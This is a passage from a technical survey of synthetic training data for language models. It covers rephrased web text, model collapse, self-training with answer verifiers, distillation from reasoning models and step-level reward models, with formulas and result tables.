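| 1.4 billion | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.297 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.354 | 0.340 | 0.356 | 0.367 |

The WRAP-style text came from the same Mistral model that Kang and colleagues used. Training on this text helped the smallest model slightly and hurt the other two, even though training on web text alone meant repeating the same pages about twice as often. Much of the text's advantage over unfiltered pages may therefore have come from cleaning them up, which a filter can do with less compute.

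The last column shows that rephrasing can still improve on web text. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train the small rephraser, with one reward for quality and others for keeping the source's meaning, layout and approximate length. According to their analysis, its output kept 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer of them than the prompted models' output did. The gain over web text fell from 14.5% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest. It rose to 4.7% when they trained the largest model for longer, because web-only training then repeated the pages even more.

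Datology AI's results are more favourable. In its small experiments, models with 1 billion weights read 20 billion tokens, half of them good web pages. The other half varied:

| Second half of the training text | Average score on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same good pages again | 45.5 |
| Lower-quality web pages | 45.6 |
| Summaries of the good pages | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1 |
| Lower-quality pages, rephrased | 48.6 |
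| Good pages, rephrased | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb, which combines several kinds of rewriting | 50.4 |

Summaries of web pages written by an 8-billion-parameter model were almost as good for training as Cosmopedia, which used a larger generator and a carefully chosen list of topics. Much of the benefit of synthetic textbooks may therefore come from packing information into fewer words rather than from the knowledge of a strong generator. Style seems to matter less. Conversations make up about 3% of web text, and increasing the share of human-written ones to 50% raised the average score by only 0.9 points.

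In the main experiments, an 8-billion-weight model trained on BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the score from 180 billion tokens of minimally curated web text, a speed-up of 7.7 times. That comparison has the same weakness as the Meta study, and BeyondWeb also started from better pages. Against Nemotron-Synth, a synthetic dataset that Nvidia made from good pages, the speed-up was 2.7 times. *BeyondWeb* reports leads over Nemotron-Synth of 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points at equal amounts of text for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, so the gain didn't disappear with size, at least in this range. The company sells the service that produced the data, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

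All three groups agree that the generator does not need to be very large. Datology AI found that quality improved when the rephraser grew from 1 to 3 billion weights and barely improved after that. The generator's task and the number of different ways it rewrites text seem to matter more than its size. When Datology AI used only one kind of rewriting, early gains leveled off in longer training runs.

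### Training without web pages

None of the Meta study's wholly synthetic corpora beat ordinary web text. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company PleIAs and several European universities, reports a different outcome for a corpus called SYNTH. They started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and produced almost 80 billion tokens in these steps:

1. Split the articles into short passages.
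2. Have a specially trained model write 100 questions about each passage. A program randomly sets the type, difficulty, language and style of each question, the kind of user who asks it, and the kind of response it should get.
3. Add the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection.
4. Have a second trained model write a chain of thought in compact notation, followed by an answer based on the two passages.
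5. Add other tasks, such as arithmetic, editing, creative writing and multiple-choice questions.

In about 20% of cases, the right response to a question is to refuse, correct a false assumption or express doubt. Without such examples, a model would learn from the corpus that every question can be answered confidently. The finished models had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning because the training text already contained instructions and chains of thought.

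The PleIAs team then trained three models with 600 million weights, the same design and the same amount of computation. It trained one on SYNTH, another on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia, and the third on educational PDFs. The latter two couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the team fine-tuned them on about 100 million tokens of conversations and exam questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tasks and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. The chains of thought explain only a small part of this lead. Without them, accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.0% on open-ended tasks and barely changed on multiple-choice ones.

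The comparison still favours SYNTH in one respect, because the SYNTH model was trained on questions and answers throughout, while its rivals were trained on them only briefly. The corpus contains no raw web text but depends on it indirectly. The model that wrote the questions started as Gemma 3, which Google had already pretrained, and a frontier model supplied the examples for the chains of thought.

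The difference from the Meta study may come from the variety of the synthetic text. *It's All Training* attributes the earlier failures to using a single template, the textbook, for everything. The difference may also come from what each team measured. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts many kinds of human documents, whereas the PleIAs team tested whether it can answer questions. A model trained only on questions and answers could do badly on the first test and well on the second.

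The choice of articles also limits what such a model can know. The team asked its largest model about subjects outside the 58,698 articles. The model, which has 13 billion weights but uses about 1 billion for each token, declined to answer in 67% of cases, compared with 20% for subjects in the corpus. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims were correct, down from 82%. A web-trained model that uses a similar number of weights declined only 7% of the time, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct. SYNTH's 600-million-weight model also scored 4.7 points below Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice questions, though Qwen's developers used more than 200 times as much text.

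### More documents with the same meaning

Making more text is easy, but each new document has to contain something new. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested how quickly a corpus runs out of new meanings. They used a model to turn each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings got similar lists. They then drew samples of increasing size and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour.

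As a sample of documents grows, each document's nearest neighbour gets closer. In moderate samples of filtered web pages, this distance shrank along a predictable curve. In very large samples, it shrank much faster, which means that near-repeats of the same content were accumulating. In Recycling-the-Web, a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, the faster shrinkage began at about a tenth of that sample size. The corpus consists of pages rewritten by the 70-billion-parameter generator in Yu and Xiong's comparison, where the generator's text added almost nothing for the largest model.

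Repeated meaning matters more to stronger models. Kazdan and colleagues compared the weight updates that a document and its translation cause. In small models, the updates depended mostly on surface features such as the language. In more capable models, they pointed in similar directions, so the translation worked almost like a second copy. Suppose a corpus has n documents but only K distinct meanings, and ρ is the share of an update that depends on meaning. The effective number of documents is then about

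n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

A corpus of 100 million documents with 10 million distinct meanings is worth about 50 million documents to a weak model with ρ = 0.1, but only about 17 million to a stronger model with ρ = 0.5. A small experiment can therefore make synthetic text look better than it will be for a large model.

This evidence is partly indirect. Kazdan and colleagues measured only one synthetic corpus, and other methods might produce more variety. Their training experiments used models with at most 344 million weights and exact copies of documents instead of rewordings. They describe the copies as a worst-case substitute.

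### Model collapse over many generations

All of these experiments trained one generation of models on text from another. Critics of synthetic data worry about repeating this process, with each new model learning from the output of the last. Shumailov and colleagues named the resulting decline "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023). *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes the stages they observed. At first, models produce fewer rare patterns while average performance looks stable. Later, their output becomes narrower and less accurate, and in extreme cases turns into nonsense.

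A bell curve shows the mechanism without a language model. Start with a curve whose variance, a measure of its width, is 1, and draw 100 numbers from it. Fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the one that makes the sample most probable. Pretraining follows the same principle. The new variance is

s² = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (x₁₀₀ − m)²] / 100,

where m is the average of the sample. The numbers lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so s² is too small on average, at 99/100 of the previous variance. Now throw away the old numbers, draw 100 from the new curve and repeat. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13%, because a few unusually wide curves pull up the average.

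Ott proves that, with a constant sample size, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 even if the formula divides by 99 instead of 100 to remove the bias. The cause is random error that each generation inherits and adds to. The expected variance stays at 1, but the typical variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000. The same thing happens to a quantity that grows by half or falls by half with equal chance at each step. Its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall together leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of where it started.

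Larger samples slow this down. Ott shows that if generation i draws Mᵢ numbers, the variance is certain to vanish if and only if the sum 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + 1/M₃ + … is infinite. The variance is therefore still certain to vanish with samples of 100, 200, 300 and so on, but not with samples of 100, 400, 900 and so on, which grow with the square of the generation number.

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) recasts the problem as a change in scaling laws. Suppose every sentence states one fact, and the i-th most common fact appears in a share of sentences proportional to 1/i². A model trained on a million human sentences will encounter roughly the 780 most common facts. The rest account for about 0.08% of sentences. With 100 million sentences, the missing share falls to about 0.008%. But if the model with 780 facts generates the next training set, a model trained on that set will still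 miss the 0.08%, however many sentences it contains. In the formula from the Meta study, the lost facts raise the floor E, which more text can't lower.

In later work, Dohmatob and colleagues claimed that even a small synthetic share can have this effect. According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob's group observed it with 1% synthetic data when training GPT-2 small (124 million weights) on children's stories. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) derives the same kind of error floor for a much simpler model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In this setting, real and synthetic examples have the same inputs, but a faulty teacher supplies the synthetic answers. If the synthetic share stays fixed, part of the teacher's error remains however much data the model is trained on. This floor grows roughly with the square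 of the synthetic share, so 1% synthetic data leaves about a ten-thousandth of the error that training on synthetic data alone would leave.

The Meta study tested the prediction of model collapse for a single generation and found no sign of it with rephrased text. Kang and colleagues estimated the lowest loss each mixture could reach, and the estimate was higher for web text alone than for any mixture with synthetic text. These estimates are extrapolated to infinitely large models and datasets. They also put textbooks alone below web text alone, although textbooks did worse in the actual runs, so the measured losses are better evidence. Kang and colleagues interpret the poor results with textbooks as consistent with model collapse, but their mixture with one third textbooks beat web text after 20 billion tokens.

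### Keeping old data and checking new data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues disputed the assumption that each generation discards earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they argued for accumulating real and synthetic data instead. Ott works out what this changes for the same kind of weighted-sum model. Suppose the model has d weights and each generation adds T new examples, with answers that come from the previous model plus random noise of variance σ². If every generation trains on all the examples so far, the expected error after i generations is

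σ²d × [1/(T − d − 1) + 1/(2(2T − d − 1)) + … + 1/(i(iT − d − 1))].

With 10 weights, 111 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, the first model's expected error is 0.1. If each generation discards the old examples, the error grows by 0.1 per generation and reaches 10 after 100 generations. If the examples accumulate, the error never rises above about 0.16, because later generations make up less of the data and their new mistakes have little effect. Generation 50, for example, supplies only a fiftieth of the data accumulated by then. Ott also proves that accumulation prevents collapse for the bell curve, even though the amount of data grows only linearly, which isn't enough when old data is discarded.

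Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't make a model better than the first one. Improvement requires new information. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proposed getting it from a verifier. Suppose 60% of a generator's statements are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct statements and 20% of the false ones. Of every 100 statements, it keeps 54 correct and 8 false ones, so 87% of the remaining text is correct. The verifier doesn't need to be able to write the statements. But if it accepts true and false statements equally often, it only makes the corpus smaller. A verifier also can't recover a rare fact that the generator never writes.

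Whether collapse occurs therefore depends on what each side assumes:

| Assumption | Consequence | How close it is to current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation learns only from the last one's output | Variety disappears unless samples grow very quickly | Far from it, because developers keep old web archives |
| Old data stays and new data joins it | Error remains bounded in the simple models | Close, although newer web pages contain unlabelled text from models |
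| A fixed share of the data has uncorrected, systematic errors | A permanent error floor | Possible, especially for textbooks written from a generator's memory |
| Source documents or a verifier correct the generator | Text can improve on the generator's unaided output | Close for rephrased pages, though the checks are imperfect |

The extreme version of model collapse is the least realistic, because developers have no reason to delete all human text. A permanent error from a fixed share of bad data is more realistic, because developers do mix synthetic and human text. Li and Zou show that in their model this error disappears if training uses synthetic data first and real data afterwards. Olmo 3's developers did roughly the opposite, putting most of their synthetic text into mid-training, after the web pages. They also wanted higher scores in mathematics and code, which ordinary web pages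 represent poorly, whereas Li and Zou measure error on the real data.

Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of rephrased text, so their experiments also provide little evidence about slow losses over several generations. Nor does working from a source document guarantee that the rephrased text is true, since the source itself may be wrong, and no program can check most ordinary prose for truth. Mathematics and programming do have automatic checks, so developers can generate many solutions and keep those that pass.

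## Training on generated solutions and on a stronger model's answers

Suppose a developer has several thousand mathematics problems with final answers but no worked solutions. The model can write the solutions, and a program can compare each final number with the known answer. Self-training turns this into a loop:

1. Sample one or more solutions to every problem from the current model.
2. Discard the solutions that the verifier rejects, which researchers call rejection sampling.
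3. Fine-tune the original model on the solutions that remain.
4. Make the result the current model and return to step 1.

As Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Human Data*, the filter replaces the model's distribution over solutions, p(y | x), with

q(y | x) = r(x, y) × p(y | x) / P(correct | x),

where r is 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one. Wrong solutions drop out and correct ones keep their relative proportions. If the model finds an algebraic solution nine times as often as a geometric one, the new training data has the same nine-to-one ratio. A method that the model never tries stays at zero. All the new information comes from the verifier, without which the loop would be the repeated copying that leads to model collapse.

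### Two early versions of the loop

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the loop on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. One of their tests was CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life. They took ten questions with worked reasoning from Wei and colleagues' paper on chain-of-thought prompting, revised the reasoning slightly, and put these examples in the prompt. The model then wrote one chain of thought for each of 9,741 training questions. The chains that ended in the right option became the training data for the next round.

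They also had the model retry the questions it got wrong. They marked the correct option in the prompt, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training, so the training examples looked as if the model had answered without it. They called this rationalization.

| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| A chain-of-thought prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
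| Self-training | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| Self-training with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the last result is almost as high as the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model that was 30 times larger and trained on answers alone. On GSM8K, the loop scored roughly three times as high as the prompted model, but still only close to 10%.

Singh and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, applied a version called ReST-EM to the much stronger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. Accuracy on the test problems rose by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 and 6.3 for a larger one. Three rounds took the larger model to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so most of the benefit came from the first round. On programming problems, a second round made the results worse. Singh and colleagues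 suspect overfitting, because the programming training set had only 2,342 problems.

Singh and colleagues also found that solutions written by the model were better training material than solutions written by people, even when both sets covered the same 5,000 or so problems with only one solution for each. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

### Hard problems drop out of the data

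The number 5,000 points to the loop's main limit. Even with 32 attempts per problem, the larger PaLM 2 found no correct solution to about a third of the MATH training set. The pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the share of problems that yield at least one usable solution:

| Success rate per attempt | Usable problems with 8 attempts | Usable problems with 32 attempts | Accepted solutions from 1,000 problems with 8 attempts |
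|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% | 4,000 |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% | 1,600 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 28% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 8 |

When a model makes eight attempts at each problem, it produces at least one accepted solution for about five in six problems if its success rate is 20%, but only about one in thirteen if its success rate is 1%. The number of accepted solutions is even more lopsided, with an average of 20 for each easier problem to every one for each harder problem, which is why Singh and colleagues capped the number per problem.

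The loop can still reach harder problems if success on easier ones raises the model's success rate on them. Zelikman and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-J to add numbers. Without hints, the model did poorly on sums of a given length until it had learned sums one digit shorter, whereas hints let it learn several lengths at once. If solving easier problems doesn't help with harder ones, the loop stops once the model no longer solves anything new. The loop also needs a model that can solve some of the problems at the outset. It failed to start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

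### Right answers from wrong arguments

A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts solutions like the one to the baker's problem, in which two arithmetic mistakes cancel. Flawed reasoning passes easily on multiple-choice questions. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so in eight attempts a model that guesses would produce at least one accepted chain of thought for about 83% of questions, the same share as a model that solved each question on 20% of its attempts. Zelikman and colleagues found chains on CommonsenseQA that simply asserted the chosen option had the required property.

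False positives matter most on hard problems. Suppose 1% of attempts at any problem reach the right number through a wrong argument. Then about one in 21 accepted solutions is bad if the model solves the problem properly 20% of the time, but half are bad if it does so only 1% of the time.

Giving the model hints and sampling with more randomness can both produce more correct answers to hard problems, but some of those answers come with incorrect reasoning. In preliminary experiments with hints, Singh and colleagues saw a substantial increase in such solutions. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling with more randomness instead of hints, and their models got worse. In the addition task, the written steps became meaningless text. Singh and colleagues sampled with similar randomness and still got good results, probably because PaLM 2 was more likely than GPT-J to have reasoned soundly when its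 answer was right.

### What failed solutions are worth

The basic loop discards every wrong solution, including any correct steps in it. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues measured the effect of discarding them. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write between 8,000 and 128,000 new problems with solutions, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on them. The error rate fell roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of examples. Doubling the data therefore removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

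Next, they had the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model solve the same problems and trained a fresh copy of the original model on its correct solutions. This worked as well as having twice as many problems from the stronger models. The original model already gave these solutions a higher probability than GPT-4's, so it could learn from them with less memorising. But adding more solutions to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it went on to make results worse.

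Setlur and colleagues blamed bad steps inside accepted solutions, and they tested this by adding more of them. They chose steps after which the model usually reached a wrong answer and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly. The verifier would have accepted all of these solutions, but a model trained on them did worse than the model that had generated them.

Their remedy was to give each step its own credit. Let Q be the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution, estimated by sampling many continuations. The credit for a step, called its advantage, is

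advantage = Q after the step − Q before the step.

Suppose the model solves the baker's problem 60% of the time. After it writes 4 × 12 = 48, the chance rises to 90%, so that step earns +0.3. If it then writes 48 − 30 = 28, the chance falls to 5%, so that step earns −0.85. Training should make the subtraction less likely and leave the multiplication alone. Estimating these chances requires only extra sampling and a final-answer check, not a separately trained step grader.

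Setlur and colleagues sampled eight wrong solutions per problem and cut each off at the first step after which continuations generally failed. They then used preference tuning to train the model to favour correct solutions over the truncated wrong ones. This performed as well as fine-tuning on correct solutions to eight times as many synthetic problems. Pairing complete correct solutions with complete wrong ones did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, because it also penalises the good steps in a failed attempt.

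The eightfold saving in data corresponds to a smaller gain in accuracy. On the fitted curves, training on eight times as many problems removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold figure also leaves out the computation for the extra continuations. The method depends on good estimates of Q. On a small path-finding puzzle, it sharply reduced errors when it started from a lightly trained model, but it did not help a model that had already memorised its training examples.

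Wrong solutions can also help to train a verifier that picks among the model's answers, as in V-STaR, a descendant of STaR. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this improved test accuracy by 4% to 17% on common mathematics and code benchmarks.

### More reliable, or more capable?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, asked how far generated problems could take an ordinary model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new problem modelled on an existing one, tried to solve it, corrected the problem if necessary, and then wrote a solution. At 7,500 examples, these problems were almost as useful as real ones, with scores of 49.5 and 50.2 on GSM8K. Li and colleagues then increased the number to 960,000 for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH:

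| LLaMA-2 7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, 7,500 examples | 49.5 | 7.9 |
| One answer, 960,000 or 480,000 examples | 82.6 | 40.6 |
| Best of 256 answers, 7,500 examples | 97.7 | 72.0 |

The last row shows pass@256, so the lightly trained model already answered most problems correctly at least once in 256 attempts. Li and colleagues found that pass@256 for the 70-billion-parameter version hardly changed as the data grew, while the share of correct answers rose steeply. They concluded that the extra data made the model more reliable without teaching it to solve new kinds of problems.

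Li and colleagues modelled each step of a solution as correct with probability a, so that a problem with s steps is solved with probability a^s. For the 7-billion model on GSM8K, a rose from 78.9% to 94.2%, which raises the chance of solving a four-step problem from 39% to 79%. Problems with many steps improved less than the formula predicted when it was fitted to shorter ones. Adding more long solutions to the data reduced that shortfall.

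However, pass@256 counts lucky guesses, and on GSM8K it was so close to 100% that it had little room to rise. Singh and colleagues also got a different result with the larger PaLM 2, where self-training improved pass@k at every k they tested, although usually most at k = 1. Their baseline had no fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues' had already been trained on 7,500 examples, so some of the gain Singh and colleagues found in pass@k may come from the first few thousand training examples.

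### Copying a reasoning model

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the solutions in Li and colleagues' experiment, so it was also distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output. A teacher can solve problems that the student never would, which removes the main obstacle in self-training. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 learned more from the larger one's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. Setlur and colleagues preferred self-generated solutions, but their student had first learned from the teacher's solutions to the same problems, so the two findings don't conflict.

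Distillation became more powerful when the teacher was a model that writes long chains of thought, checks them and starts again when something fails. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a teacher, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained mainly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples, without applying reinforcement learning to these students. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and the teacher 79.8%.

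Reinforcement learning alone did much less for a model of that size. *DAPO* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's attempt on the same 32-billion Qwen base scored 47, and that an improved method scored 50 with half as many training steps. Distillation is therefore the better choice for a small model when a strong teacher exists, though this comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher.

*DeepDistill* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter student model trained only by supervised fine-tuning scored 79.2 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, almost the same as R1. The gap was larger on GPQA's science questions, where the student scored 65.7 and R1 scored 71.5.

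Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the smallest dataset that would work. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a chain of thought for each. They removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long chains of thought. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

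| Training data for Qwen2.5 32B | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None beyond its original training | 26.7 |
| 1,000 examples chosen at random | 36.7 |
| 1,000 examples chosen for variety alone | 26.7 |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 |
| The teacher, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0 |

Training on the full set took 394 processor-hours instead of 7, and the resulting model solved one more problem out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Muennighoff and colleagues also raised the student's score to 56.7 without further training, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning and letting it continue.

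Only 53.6% of the selected chains ended in a correct answer, which makes it hard to believe that the student learned mathematics from them. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and the examples merely activated that ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion. Setlur and colleagues' finding that bad steps do harm may still hold for larger datasets of short solutions, where the model has many more chances to memorise a particular mistake.

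If small datasets only activate an ability, they should fail where pretraining left little to activate. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) trained Qwen models of several sizes on the s1 examples and tested them beside DeepSeek's students:

| Weights | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, DeepSeek's student | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, DeepSeek's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.6 | 81.8 | 6.7 | 40.0 |
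| 7 billion | 74.0 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| 14 billion | 79.4 | 90.4 | 23.3 | 58.6 |
| 32 billion | 87.0 | 91.4 | 36.7 | 83.3 |

On MATH, the difference shrinks from 39 points to 4 as the models grow. On the harder AIME problems, it remains large at every size. The AIME figures are noisy because one problem is worth about 3.3 points. These scores also differ from those DeepSeek and Muennighoff's group published for their own 32-billion-parameter models, and the two series had different teacher models. Still, the pattern suggests a thousand examples can be enough for a large model on moderately hard problems, while smaller models and harder problems need far more.

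Open projects have therefore built large datasets too. *OpenThoughts* (2025) released 1.2 million examples and a 7-billion-parameter student called OpenThinker3. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) later tested models as agents that carry out tasks over many turns. OpenThinker3 averaged 0.6, and DeepSeek's student of the same size averaged 0.5. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for software tasks scored only 3.0, so small size partly explains the low scores, but training on long chains of thought about mathematics did not produce skill at using tools.

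### When the student writes and the teacher scores

A student model that learns from finished solutions trains only on the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and may reach situations that never occurred in training. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write a solution and the teacher compute the probability of each token in it. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), this reduces the build-up of errors and assigns credit to individual tokens more precisely.

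The standard objective, as given in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), is to minimise the average over the student's own solutions of

Σₜ KL( π_S(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_T(· | x, y₍<t₎) ),

where π_S and π_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token, given the problem x and what the student has written so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are:

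KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(v) × log( S(v) / T(v) ),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero only when student and teacher agree exactly.

Computing this sum for every position takes a lot of memory. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the 16 tokens that the student considers most likely. The cheapest and most common version, according to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), looks only at the token that the student actually wrote. That token gets the reward

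log π_T(token) − log π_S(token).

Suppose the student has written "48 − 30 =" in the baker's problem. It gives 28 a probability of 0.5 and 18 a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.98. If the student writes 28, the reward is log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. If it writes 18, the reward is log(0.98/0.4), or about +0.9. These rewards can be calculated without knowing the answer, and the correct multiplication earlier in the solution is scored separately.

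Self-training stalls when all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, but a teacher model still provides a signal at every token of those attempts. A 10,000-token solution gets 10,000 scores from the teacher, compared with one from checking the final answer.

The choice of training objective affects how varied the student's solutions are. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that its objective penalizes the student for putting probability where the teacher puts none but not for dropping approaches that the teacher would also use, although dropping one does carry a smaller penalty. Suppose the teacher uses algebra half the time, geometry 49.9% of the time and a guess 0.1% of the time. A student that always uses algebra has a divergence of log(1/0.5), about 0.7, while one that splits its attempts equally between algebra and guessing has a divergence of about 3.1. Training therefore removes the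 guesses much more strongly than it restores the geometry, which is good for a single answer but may leave less variety across many attempts.

With a student of 8 billion weights and a teacher of 32 billion, on-policy distillation uses less computation than reinforcement learning with an automatic check if it needs fewer than half as many solutions. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so the student uses about 64 billion operations to write a token and learn from it. The teacher uses another 64 billion to score the token, which doubles the total. The teacher can score a whole solution in parallel, so it adds less waiting time than the operation count suggests.

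### Catching up with the teacher

Students in these experiments got close to their teachers but not past them:

| Student | Teacher | Benchmark | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | MATH | 52.8 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 32B (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek R1 | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

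In the first two rows, the teacher model belonged to another organisation, and the students' developers needed only its written output. Muennighoff and colleagues closed about 70% of the gap between Qwen and Gemini on AIME with 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter student slightly outscored the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on MATH, but not the newer version that wrote its training data. These results show that distillation can quickly and cheaply narrow a gap between developers on a particular benchmark.

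It is weaker evidence about the overall gap between their models. When Li and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model only on problems like those in GSM8K, it scored 90.6 on GSM8K but 22 on a Hungarian school-leaving exam. Mixing in competition problems raised the exam score to 65, close to GPT-4's 68. A student can therefore match its teacher on the kinds of problems it was trained on but remain far behind on others, as OpenThinker3 did on agent tasks. These experiments also don't measure how much of a company's progress in catching up with its rivals comes from distillation, because a new commercial model also differs in its pretraining data, size and reinforcement learning.

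Improving the most capable model is harder because it has no stronger teacher. On-policy distillation from a single teacher doesn't train the student to surpass that teacher, since the objective reaches its minimum when the two models agree. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* describes a version with several teachers that sends each question to a specialist in its field. The student could become better overall than any one teacher, but the objective still doesn't reward it for beating a specialist in that specialist's own field.

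A verifier does not impose this limit, because it can accept a solution that no existing model produces reliably. DeepSeek's teacher gained its ability through reinforcement learning on checked answers, and the students then learned it from the teacher's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes distillation as an economical way to pass an ability to other models, but suggests that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

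## Models that grade individual reasoning steps

A process reward model takes a problem and a proposed solution and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Unlike a program that compares final answers, it can detect faulty reasoning behind a right answer, and it works on problems whose answer nobody knows yet. A user can therefore have a language model generate many solutions to a new problem and keep the one with the best scores, a procedure called best-of-N selection.

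### From step labels to a choice

Developers usually build and use a step grader like this:

1. Have a model write solutions to many problems, with a line break after each step.
2. Label the steps as correct or incorrect up to the first error. After that point, it is unclear what "correct" means, because a valid calculation may start from a wrong number.
3. Fine-tune a language model to predict the label at the end of each step. If y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the model's score, training raises the sum of y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) over all steps.
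4. For a new problem, sample N solutions, combine the step scores of each into one number, and return the solution with the highest number.

How the scores are combined affects which solution wins. Take two solutions with four steps each:

| | Step scores | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Solution B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.50, 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

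Solution B has the higher average score, although its third step is as likely to be wrong as right. Since one wrong step can ruin a solution, developers generally use the product or the minimum of the step scores instead, and both favour A. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.

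Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions. A solution with 20 steps that each score 0.97 gets 0.97^20, or about 0.54, and ranks below a solution with five steps that each score 0.90, which gets 0.59. Ranking by the lowest step score would put the longer solution first. Some penalty is reasonable, because a longer argument has more steps that could be wrong, but a solution can also have more steps just because it contains more line breaks.

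### Step labels on grade-school problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. One version of the model learned only from final answers, by training on its own solutions that ended in the right number. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the training text shows every step.

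They also trained two graders, one on final answers and the other on 9,856 step labels, which came from people marking the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. Each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a grader's scores decided the answer.

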